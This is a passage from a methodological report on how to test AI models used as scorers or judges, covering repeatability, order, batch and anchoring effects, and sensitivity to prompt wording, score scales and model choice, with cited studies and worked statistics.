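The evaluator must then switch off any cache that stores replies. With such a cache on, the model scores a submission once and the software returns that score every time, which looks like perfect repeatability. Prompt caching, by contrast, reuses some of the processing but still generates a new reply. It can cause small variations, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a widely used program for running models. The evaluator should turn prompt caching off for the main test and, if the live system will use it, repeat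 the test with it on.

Each run should be a new request with no earlier scores in the conversation. Spreading the runs over different times of day exposes them to different server loads.

Three runs per submission are enough to estimate the typical spread across a hundred submissions, but they give only a rough estimate for any single submission. If the noise follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for a single submission's standard deviation extends from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate from three runs. With ten runs, it extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. It is reasonable to score every submission three times and those near the cut score at least ten times.

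The evaluator should report the spread for each submission as well as the average spread. An average of one mark might mean that every essay's score varies by about a mark, or that nine in ten scores never vary and the tenth varies by ten marks. Lau found something like the second pattern. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave most chatbot answers the same accuracy score in all ten runs, but gave a few of them 0 in some runs and 1 in others, the lowest and highest possible scores.

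To detect drift, the evaluator rescores a fixed reference set every week or so. If the set has 50 essays, each scored four times a week, and run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 4 marks, the weekly average of the 200 scores has a standard error of 0.28 marks. The difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of 0.40 marks, so a shift of more than 0.8 marks would happen by chance only about one week in 20.

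The overall average can stay the same when some essays' scores rise and others fall, so the evaluator should also compare each essay's four-run average between weeks. Noise alone would give these differences a standard deviation of about 2.8 marks. A much wider spread would mean that individual scores had drifted.

The reference set also helps when a provider retires a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail, so nobody can keep using a fixed version of a commercial model indefinitely. The evaluator can run the replacement on the reference set before the old model becomes unavailable.

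### How much scores vary in practice

In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests on MT-Bench, the alpha across three runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen 3. The researchers used open models they could run themselves, and all three are now old. They also tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in self-agreement. Adding runs gives a more precise measure of a scorer's inconsistency but doesn't make any single score more consistent.

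Later results are mostly better but vary by task. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 picked the same winner in all three runs in 76.3% of cases. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read comments from 11,020 fans and predicted the rating each would give. It predicted the same rating in all three runs for 80.9% of fans, and two runs almost never differed by more than one point.

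An AI's scores can have a high reliability coefficient and still change slightly from run to run quite often. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models score 996 short science answers three times each. The ICC for a single run was between 0.935 and 0.977, which most testing specialists would call excellent. But GPT gave exactly the same score only 36% of the time, Qwen 41% and DeepSeek 72%. GPT's scores differed between runs by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 4. A difference that small hardly affects an ICC when answers range from excellent to irrelevant, but it could change the result for a student near the cut score.

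Averages over many submissions hide even more of the variation in individual scores. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about computer code, GPT-5.4 Mini rescored 900 answers from nine models. Each model's average stayed within 1.15 points of its original value on a 100-point scale. Each average covers 100 answers, so independent noise of 5 points in each answer's score would add only 0.5 points of noise to the average. The result is reassuring for someone ranking the nine models, but it doesn't show that a student's single score would be as stable.

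Lau tested whether setting the temperature to 0 makes scores repeatable, using five models, ten runs and questions that users had asked a company's chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Flash became almost perfectly repeatable, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini clearly improved, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 barely did. Scores for completeness varied more than scores for relevance or accuracy, so an evaluator should check each criterion separately.

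In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that question. The medians were lower, at 4% and 6%, because many questions produced almost no disagreement, but 28% of questions had a rate above 20%. At temperature 0, the average rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so the order may have caused some of the changes, rather than run-to-run noise.

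Reasoning may make scores less repeatable. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an AI judge checked 400 code changes five times against fixed criteria. Its verdicts varied more with a medium amount of reasoning than with none. Repeatability figures obtained without reasoning, including most of those in Norman and colleagues' table, may therefore be too high for a scorer that reasons. The study did not compare the accuracy of the two settings, so reasoning may still be worth using if it makes scores more valid.

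The way the evaluator asks for scores can also affect how much they vary between runs. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) compared two scoring protocols. The standard deviation between runs stayed at about 3.1 points for a Gemma 4 model but rose from 5.69 to 12.64 for a Nemotron model. An evaluator who changes the protocol therefore needs to rerun the repeat test.

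### What averaging several runs can fix

One run's score is the deserved score plus an error that every run shares, plus an error specific to that run. Averaging n independent runs shrinks only the last part:

noise left in the average = noise in one run / √n

Averaging four runs halves the run-to-run noise, and averaging sixteen halves it again. For the Brazilian essays in Sunkavalli's study, averaging ten runs of one model would cut this noise from 43 points to 14 but leave the stable pattern noise at 61. The combined noise would fall by only a sixth, with ten times the computing.

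When the model returns a choice instead of a number, the evaluator can take a majority vote. Yagubyan measured how often the verdict from fewer trials matched the verdict from all 50. One trial matched 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90% and eleven trials 95%. These are averages over easy and hard questions. For the 15 questions with the most variable verdicts, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The paper's abstract doesn't make clear that its figure of 15 trials is for the 90% target.

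Close cases need many runs before the majority vote is stable. If a model chooses A in 90% of runs, the majority of three runs will favor A 97% of the time. If it chooses A in only 60% of runs, the majority will favor A 65% of the time with three runs, 75% with eleven, and about 93% with 51. A split this close usually means that the model can barely separate the two submissions, so reporting a tie may be more honest than adding runs.

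Voting can also bring a model closer to human judgements. Haldar and Hockenmaier had models decide whether summaries matched their source articles. A majority vote of three raised accuracy against human labels from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points across the three models, and the researchers concluded that repeatability trades off against performance. But none of these losses exceeded one standard deviation of the single-run results, so the evidence for a trade-off is weak.

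Averaging repeated runs does not remove an error that every run shares. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested two small models, LLaMA and Qwen, on a 100-point scale. LLaMA's scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.28 across three runs, but they were 27.7 points away from the average of nine human raters. Qwen's standard deviation was slightly higher, at 0.40, and its scores were 18.6 points away. Averaging more runs could close very little of either gap.

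LLaMA's scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the human average, and Qwen's had a correlation of 0.340. Disagreement among the humans doesn't explain these gaps, because the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Two models are too few to show whether more repeatable scorers generally agree with people more or less.

### Whether human markers repeat their own scores

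A fair comparison would need data on how often human markers repeat their own scores on the same submissions, but such data are scarce. Haldar and Hockenmaier found none in the benchmarks they used, although they say researchers on essay marking routinely report them. They argue that human self-agreement should set the upper limit on what people expect from a model.

Researchers sometimes compare a model's agreement with itself to the agreement between different people. Yagubyan, for instance, compares the models' 86% agreement with themselves to the 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench. This comparison favours the models, because two people can differ in how strictly they score and how they weigh the criteria, while repeated runs of one model share both. The 76% agreement between Yagubyan's two models is more comparable to the human figure.

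Agreement between people does at least set a lower limit on how consistent they are with themselves. If two markers' random errors are independent, then

r₁₂ ≤ √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two markers, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are each marker's correlation with their own repeated scores. The two instructors in Kim and colleagues' study had an ICC of 0.819 with each other. If they were equally consistent, each would therefore have a correlation of at least about 0.82 with their own repeated marks. The real figure could be much higher, so Zhao and Li's 0.935 to 0.977 doesn't show that models repeat themselves better than instructors do.

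To measure how consistently a human marker scores the same script, an evaluator can slip clean copies of scripts the marker has already scored into a later batch, after enough weeks that the marker is unlikely to recognise them. The standard deviation of the differences between the two sets of marks, divided by √2, gives the marker's own noise, which the evaluator can compare with the AI's run-to-run noise on the same scripts.

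## Testing for order and anchoring effects

A repeat test keeps everything the same, so it can't show whether a score depends on what the AI has just read. The AI might score two equally good bids differently because it read one second, read one after a run of weak bids, or saw another marker's score for one. At least five such effects are worth testing separately, because they have different remedies.

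| Effect | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|
| Position in a two-way comparison | The same pair with the order swapped |
| Place in a batch | The same batch with the order rotated |
| Carry-over from earlier submissions | A fresh conversation and one that already contains verdicts |
| One criterion's score pulling the next | Criteria scored together and in separate requests |
| A visible earlier score | The same submission with a high number, a low number and none |

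The repeat test supplies the baseline for all five, because some results would change anyway.

### Judging a pair in both orders

To measure position bias, the evaluator has the AI judge every pair twice, once in each order, and calculates two numbers:

flip rate = pairs whose winner changes with the order / all pairs

position bias = | share of verdicts for the first-placed submission − ½ |

Suppose two AI scorers each judge 100 pairs of essays in both orders, which makes 200 verdicts per scorer, with no ties.

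| | Same essay wins both times | First-placed essay wins both times | Second-placed essay wins both times | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 70 | 16 | 14 | 30% | 0.01 |
| Scorer B | 98 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 0.01 |

The first-placed essay wins 102 of the 200 verdicts, or 51%, for both scorer A (70 + 32) and scorer B (98 + 4). Their position bias is identical, but the order decided the results for 30 pairs of students with scorer A and only 2 with scorer B. Scorer A favours the first essay in some of those 30 pairs and the second in others, so these preferences nearly cancel in the average.

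Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of only 0.013 on MT-Bench, but its flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, was 13.7%. Their figures for Qwen 3 8B are hard to reconcile. Without ties, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate, so the model's bias of 0.192 would require a flip rate of at least 38%, but the paper gives 19%. Either ties have a large effect on these figures or the two measures come from different sets of verdicts.

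*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) collected over 150,000 judgements from 15 models, most of them now old. On MT-Bench, GPT-4-Turbo picked the same answer in both orders for only 75% of pairs. Its net position preference was 0.02, on a scale from −1 (always the first answer) to 1 (always the second).

Some of those flips were probably noise. When Shi and colleagues sent each request in a sample three times, GPT-4-Turbo's most common verdict made up 94% of its verdicts. At that rate, two runs in the same order would disagree about 12% of the time, so noise could account for nearly half of its 25% flip rate. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when a request was repeated, but it flipped on 24% of pairs, so the order must have caused nearly all of its flips.

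Consistency also fell when the models had to pick the best of three answers instead of the better of two, from 76% to 68% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A buyer who wants an AI to choose among several bids at once should therefore test it on that task rather than rely on results from pairs.

Flips were most common when the two answers were close in quality. This is partly reassuring, since a scorer that flips between two equally good essays isn't choosing a bad one. But these pairs are the comparable cases this report covers, and if only one of the two essays can win a scholarship, the order in which they were presented decides who gets it.

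Order effects can be large but have little effect on agreement with human scores. *LCES* (2025), which scores essays by comparing them in pairs, found that Mistral-7B changed 51.4% of its verdicts on TOEFL essays when the order of the pair changed. Correcting for this raised the quadratic weighted kappa with human scores only from 0.510 to 0.536. For GPT-4o-mini, the correction lowered it slightly, from 0.664 to 0.658. Each essay is compared many times, so the errors largely average out in its final score. None of these experiments had people judge the same pairs in both orders, so they can't show whether a human panel would change its verdicts less often.

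### Scoring many submissions in one prompt

Operators can save money by scoring many submissions in one prompt. To test whether position affects the scores, the evaluator rotates the batch so that every submission appears near the start, in the middle and near the end, then compares the average scores for each position. Rotation leaves most submissions with the same neighbours, so the evaluator should also shuffle the submissions into new batches.

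*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compared the scores models gave to passages at different positions in a batch when rating their relevance to a search. GPT-4o's scores in a batch were close to those it gave when rating passages one at a time. Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave far lower scores in a batch than individually, except to passages at the very front.

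*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), the most thorough test of batching, includes real marking. Five small open models marked 2,000 short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, first alone and then in random batches of 25. Moving an answer to a new batch changed whether it counted as correct in 11% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Renaming the labels on the answers or rewording the instructions did so in 4% to 8%. One model marked a right answer correct when it was alone, partially correct in two batches, and correct in a third. Four larger models, tested on this task and on judging harmful comments, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

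A conventional accuracy check would have missed most of the effect of batching. Across the two tasks, batching changed how well the five models' rankings of submissions matched the human labels by at most 0.033, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had a larger effect on how severely the models graded. For example, Qwen3-4B marked 43% of the science answers correct when it saw them one at a time and 34% when it saw them in batches.

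Small changes in scores can cause so many changed decisions because of how scores cluster around a cut. Suppose a submission gets two scores in two different batches, and the batches contribute a share D of the variance in scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and the cut score is at the median, the chance that the two scores fall on opposite sides of it is

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π

A batch effect that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores changes 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% changes 14.4%. The percentage of decisions changed grows roughly with the square root of the batch effect's share of the variance, so even an effect that looks negligible in the scores can change many decisions.

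Xie and Alanwar also separated the causes of the difference between batches. The order of the neighbouring answers explained 42% to 69% of it, the scored answer's own position explained 9% to 32%, and the choice of other answers in the batch explained most of the rest. Batching had less effect on star ratings for reviews, where the text usually makes the right rating obvious. On that task, a new batch changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

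### Carry-over within a conversation

An operator may send submissions one after another in the same conversation, so the model's input includes the earlier submissions and their verdicts. To test whether these affect the score, the evaluator has the model score each submission in a fresh conversation, after several weak submissions, and after several strong ones.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts shift a model's answers, using 12 models on yes-or-no judgements of computer code, online comments and meals. Each item followed 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, of which 90% were "yes" or 90% were "no". The earlier verdicts moved the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average, and five had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large on items where the model was already uncertain as on the rest. Temkit describes the shift as towards the earlier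 verdicts, but the paper's formula, read literally, gives it the opposite sign. The size of the shift is also uncertain because 7% of replies were unreadable, and the effect would almost disappear if all of those had gone against it.

People's judgements also depend on what came before, and often move in the opposite direction from the previous case. Margaret Spear's 1997 study *The Influence of Contrast Effects upon Teachers' Marks* found that teachers marked good work more generously when it followed weaker work. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an asylum claim after granting the previous one.

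If Temkit is right about the direction of the effect, an AI would score a submission higher after a strong one, while these human judges would score it lower. The comparison is loose, however, because Temkit chose the histories and made them very one-sided, whereas the asylum cases arrived in their ordinary order. A university could make a fairer comparison by giving examiners and the AI the same essays in the same sequences.

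### One criterion's score pulling the next

Many mark schemes have separate scores for qualities such as argument, evidence and style. When a model writes these in one reply, it generates each later score with the previous ones already in its input.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries on four qualities in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores. In a second test, GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores agreed best with the experts' when it scored coherence first, with a correlation of 0.400, compared with 0.359 when it scored coherence third and 0.368 when it scored it fourth.

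A correlation of 0.979 could occur even if neither score influenced the other, because a model might be unable to tell the two qualities apart even when it scores them separately. To measure the effect of joint scoring, the evaluator therefore needs to compare the correlation when the model scores both qualities together with the correlation when it scores them in separate requests.

Sunkavalli compared essay scores requested for all criteria at once with scores requested separately for each criterion. Separate requests halved what testing specialists call the halo effect, in which scores on different criteria resemble one another more than the essay's real qualities explain.

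Sunkavalli also measured halo in trained human markers with the same statistic, so halo is one of the few order or anchoring effects for which models and people can be compared directly. A first analysis compared them on different essay tests and suggested that the models had at least as much halo as people. When both scored the same tests, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. This is a reason not to assume that the gap Stureborg and colleagues found between GPT-4 and experts is typical of essay marking.

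### A visible earlier score

Anchoring is the pull of a number or judgement that the scorer has already seen, such as a first marker's mark. The test shows the AI the same submissions with a high earlier mark, a low one and none, and assigns those marks at random. Suppose an AI gives a set of essays an average of 66 when the earlier mark is 75, 62 when it is 55, and 65 when there is none. The strength of the pull is

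(66 − 62) / (75 − 55) = 0.2

The AI's score therefore rises by one mark for every five-mark increase in the number it is shown. Compared with the version without a number, the low mark lowered the average score by 3 and the high mark raised it by 1.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below 4. This lowered the average score by 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and their pass rates by 22 and 14 percentage points. Results for two of the Llama models hardly changed.

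The experiment included no high earlier scores, so it can't separate anchoring on a number from a reaction to learning that a text has already failed. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, with almost no difference between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9, which suggests a reaction to the failed attempt. On a summary, though, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, as anchoring predicts.

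Another of their experiments is closer to second marking. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older system had classified wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did.

In the classic experiment on people, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recount, Amos Tversky and Kahneman had participants watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates were 25% and 45%, respectively. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) gave models high and low hints in estimation questions and found that the stronger models' answers consistently moved toward the hints. The two designs are comparable, but both test estimates of facts, not marks for essays.

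The closest evidence on human marking comes from Roger Murphy's 1979 study *Removing the Marks from Examination Scripts before Re-Marking Them*, which found that second marks stayed closer to the first when examiners could see the original marks and comments. This resembles GPT-4.1's tendency not to correct a visible label, but nobody in these studies gave people and models the same scripts with the same planted marks.

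### When an AI's score anchors the person checking it

Organisations often promise that a person will check the AI's score. If that person sees the score first, the check may mostly confirm it.

Radiology provides strong experimental evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Right suggestions may have raised accuracy, so the gap may overstate how much wrong ones lowered it. Assigning a scan to one of several ordered categories is similar to placing an essay in a band, but examiners might rely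 on an AI more or less than radiologists do.

Seeing an earlier score can make a checker's mark more accurate if that score is reasonably good and the checker's own judgement is noisy. The larger problem is that it hides disagreement. Suppose two markers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 marks, and a script goes to a third marker when they differ by more than 8. If neither sees the other's mark, about 16% of scripts go to a third marker. If the second marker moves 40% of the way towards the first mark, only about 2% do. The average of the two marks becomes only slightly less accurate, but the organisation loses most of its warnings that a script is hard to mark.

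Anchoring also inflates agreement figures. In the same example, it shrinks the typical difference between the two markers by 40%, so a report that human checkers "agree closely" with an AI means little if they saw its scores first. To measure the effect, an organisation can give checkers practice scripts with the AI's score randomly raised, lowered or hidden, then calculate the pull as above. Practice scripts are needed because altering scores on live ones would put candidates at risk.

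### What the remedies remove and what they cost

Judging each pair in both orders cancels out any overall preference for one position, because each submission appears once in each position. It doesn't settle the pairs where the verdict changes with the order. Zheng and colleagues counted those as ties, but someone still has to break the tie when there is only one prize. Using both orders also doubles the number of requests, though this may be cheap. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) put the cost of comparing two research proposals at $0.0046, so comparing all 1,225 pairs among 50 proposals would cost about $6 in one order and $11 in both.

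Scoring each submission in a fresh request eliminates batch and carry-over effects, because no other submission is in the model's input. However, the model has to process the instructions every time. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which batches of 25 to 100 items saved more than 80% of the processing cost, but they recommend scoring ambiguous items separately with prompt caching on, which recovers most of that saving.

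Averaging over different orders of a batch is a poor substitute for scoring each item alone. When Xie and Alanwar took a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, at nine times the cost, 52% to 60% of the decisions that batching had changed stayed changed. Even a vote over fifteen different random batches gave a different decision from scoring alone for 8% to 18% of items. Temkit suggests mixing likely passes and fails when a conversation must hold many items, but expects some drift towards "no" to remain.

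Scoring each criterion in a separate request takes about five times as many calls on a five-criterion mark scheme, and in Sunkavalli's test it removed only half of the halo effect. It is most worthwhile when students receive the individual scores as feedback. If only the total counts, the evaluator should first check whether separate scoring changes the total.

When the second scorer is an AI, hiding the earlier score removes that source of anchoring at no extra cost. Telling the model to ignore the earlier score is less reliable. In one of Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 without a warning, 0.46 with one, and 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. In their message-classification test, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy. Warnings may therefore help on some tasks, but an operator would have to test them on each one.

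Blind scoring costs much more with human checkers, because the checker has to mark the script from scratch. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 scripts would take 250 hours. An organisation that can't afford this could score a random sample blind, along with every script near the cut score. The checker should record a mark before seeing the AI's, and the organisation should keep that mark even if the checker later changes it.

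## Testing sensitivity to prompts, scales and writing style

Two universities could use the same model and mark scheme and still give an essay different marks because they worded their prompts differently. Within one university, two equally good essays could get different marks because one student writes more formally. A university can choose one prompt, score scale and model for everyone, but it can't choose how its students write. It therefore needs to test the effect of its own choices separately from the effect of features of the submissions.

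### Prompt wording

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o which of two business models an investor would think more likely to succeed. They ran each of five wordings 20 times and compared the average probabilities the model gave to its answers. Replacing "likely" with "probable" changed the average by about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Replacing "is more likely to succeed" with "has the greater likelihood of success" changed it by 16.5 points. When the investor clause was moved to the end of the question, the average differed from those for the other wordings by 8 to 28 points.

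Asking GPT-4o to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder made a difference of 85 points. However, changing the role changes the question, and a person playing the two roles might also give different answers. All these figures come from a single pair of business models, so they are weak evidence of how large the effects usually are.

Yagubyan compared two prompts on ten questions with two models. The model's more common verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 question-model pairs. One prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

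*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), a much larger study, had Gemma 3 27B rate the quality of 2,780 health and life science articles from their titles and abstracts, using 58 similar prompts. Among prompts with the same meaning, the correlation with one expert's ratings ranged from 0.176 to 0.279. The prompts that worked best for Gemma tended to work worst for a small ChatGPT model, so an organisation can't safely reuse a prompt tested on a different model.

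Some scoring tasks are less sensitive to prompt wording. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used GPT-4o to score reasoning patterns in forecasters' explanations and found that superficial changes to the prompt made little difference. Looking for a defined pattern may require less interpretation than judging how good a text is.

### Rubric length and worked examples

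*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compared a short prompt with a long one that contained the full rubric. The short prompt gave only the scale and, if there were several traits to score, their names. Five open models scored three collections of essays, and Llama 3.1 70B agreed best with the human scores. The table gives its quadratic weighted kappas.

| Essays | Scores requested | Short prompt | Full rubric |
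|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0: 24,728 essays by US school students | One overall score | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| ELLIPSE: 6,482 essays by English learners | Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |
| DREsS: 8,487 essays by English learners | Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |

The full rubric gave better agreement on overall scores for all five models. On trait scores, the short prompt did better in seven of the ten comparisons, the full rubric in two, and they tied in one. The paper suggests that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another, but it does not test this.

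A short prompt that gives the model only the word "cohesion" leaves it to supply its own definition, which may not match the one the university published for its students. A university that finds a short prompt works better should check that the scores still follow its published criteria.

The models marked grammar harshly with both prompts. On ELLIPSE's scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar an average of 1.04 points below the human raters with the short prompt and 0.95 below with the full rubric. For cohesion, the gaps were 0.12 and 0.55. The prompts did not mention the writers' language background, which human raters often take into account, so the models may have applied the standard for a native speaker. If so, stating the expected standard in the prompt might help. The study tested only open models and gave them no worked examples, so results may differ with other set-ups.

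Worked examples can improve marking, but the choice of examples also needs testing. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) cites earlier research in which a few examples from near the score boundaries made models follow the rubric more closely. In that research, the choice of examples mattered as much as their number. An evaluator can prepare two or three equally suitable sets of examples and check whether swapping them changes the scores.

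### The score scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of the scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on every scale. The items came from six benchmarks covering tasks such as judging toxic language, news summaries and chatbot answers. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

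| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but the best and worst scales differed by only about one percentage point in the average gap between students and models. With 150 items, the 95% confidence interval around an ICC of 0.853 is roughly 0.80 to 0.89. The best scale also depended on the task, and was 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0–10 for MT-Bench.

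Pooling such varied items probably raised the ICCs in the table. On news summaries, truthfulness questions and MT-Bench, no scale produced an ICC above 0.59.

Li and colleagues also converted each model's scores on the different scales to a common range and measured how well they agreed. The average ICC was about 0.95 for toxic language but only 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. Some of this inconsistency is run-to-run noise, since the models ran at a temperature of 1. Even so, a university that switches from marks out of 20 to marks out of 100 should retest its AI scorer rather than assume that each mark will be five times larger.

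The allowed steps between scores matter as well as the range. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation*, Gemma gave three stars to 2,643 of the 2,780 articles when one prompt asked for a whole number of stars from one to four. Prompts that allowed any value in between produced 14 to 18 different scores, which tended to correlate more strongly with the expert's ratings. Allowing fractions can therefore help even if the organisation later rounds the scores to bands.

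### The choice of model

Changing the language model can reverse a result. When Camuffo and colleagues gave six language models the same pair of business models 20 times, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first one every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven companies score 1,946 earnings call transcripts on thirteen measures, using identical prompts. On average, differences between transcripts that the models agreed on accounted for only 34% of the variance in scores. Differences in the models' overall severity accounted for 33%, and their different reactions to individual transcripts for 32%. The study used inexpensive models from late 2025. Newer, more capable models disagreed less, but still substantially.

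More explicit instructions did not make the models agree more. Under one prompt, the models had to count the specific details in a transcript, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. The average rank correlation between models on this measure was 0.23, the lowest of the thirteen measures, compared with 0.85 for how positive the transcript was. But the models had no tools for counting, and the transcripts averaged about 3,900 words, so the low correlation may be due more to poor counting than to a problem with explicit criteria.

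A new version of a model can also mark differently from the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same company, on the Brazilian essays. The average mark changed in every pair, by between 19 and 133 points on the 1,000-point scale. The largest change came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, which was much harsher. A university that made this change between two year groups would see much lower marks even if the students' work were equally good.

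### Crossing prompts with submissions

To measure how much wording matters, the evaluator writes several prompts that the organisation could reasonably have chosen and scores the same submissions several times with each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* says the prompts should share the same task or rubric, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Changing any of these may change what the score measures, so those changes need separate tests.

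*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a prompt in its original form, with a typo, with different line breaks, and paraphrased. An evaluator could also ask several colleagues to each write a prompt from the same mark scheme, to test how much the scores depend on who wrote the prompt.

For a single model, the variance splits as follows:

total = σ²(submission) + σ²(prompt) + σ²(submission × prompt) + σ²(run)

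prompt's share = [σ²(prompt) + σ²(submission × prompt)] / total

Suppose an evaluator scores 100 essays with five prompts, running each prompt three times per essay, for 1,500 scores in total. On a 100-mark scale, the four variances are 64, 4, 9 and 4. The prompt's share is then (4 + 9) / 81, or 16%. Even if the evaluator averaged many runs to remove the run-to-run noise, an essay's marks under two of these prompts would still differ by more than 5 about a third of the time (the standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × 13), or 5.1).

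The prompt term is level noise between prompts. The submission × prompt term is pattern noise, which remains even when the organisation uses one prompt for everyone. The evaluator should report both terms, the share of pass/fail decisions that differ between prompts, and the share that differ between two runs of the same prompt.

A prompt's effect can look small when averaged across models. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of model accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy for 1.2%, but a further 5.6% came from strategies having different effects on different models. For an organisation that has already chosen its model, both of these last two are effects of the prompt, and together they account for 6.8% of the variance. Sunkavalli found a similar interaction between wording and model. Rewording the rubric considerably changed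 the ranking of models by harshness on the English essays but hardly changed it on the Portuguese ones.

*Knowledge without Wisdom*, by contrast, found that three common prompting strategies contributed little variance compared with other sources, even counting their interactions with models. Results differ this much between tasks, so an organisation needs to run the test on its own submissions.

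### Fixing the prompts before seeing the results

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports only the best one will overstate how well the AI agrees with the panel. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and each would produce scores that correlate at 0.50 with the panel's on an unlimited supply of essays. On a sample of 100 essays, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.075. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 estimates would average about 0.64. Because the prompts are tested on the same essays, they would share some of their errors, which would make the overstatement smaller but not eliminate it.

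Dropping prompts after seeing their scores also spoils the crossed design. If one of five prompts gives results far from the others and the evaluator removes it as "badly worded", the share of variance due to prompts falls, and the evaluator would then understate how much the scores depend on wording.

Camuffo and colleagues compare prompt-tweaking to p-hacking, in which researchers keep changing an analysis until it gives the result they want. They recommend registering the procedure in advance. An organisation could try out prompts on one set of submissions, then record the chosen prompt, scale, model and statistics before testing them on a second set. The record should also list the alternative prompts for the crossed test. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data, and reported the predictions that failed as well as those that succeeded.

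Choosing a prompt after seeing live scores is even worse. Different prompts can produce different winners, so a buyer who sees the results from five prompts before picking one may in effect be picking the winning bidder.

### Changing one feature of a submission

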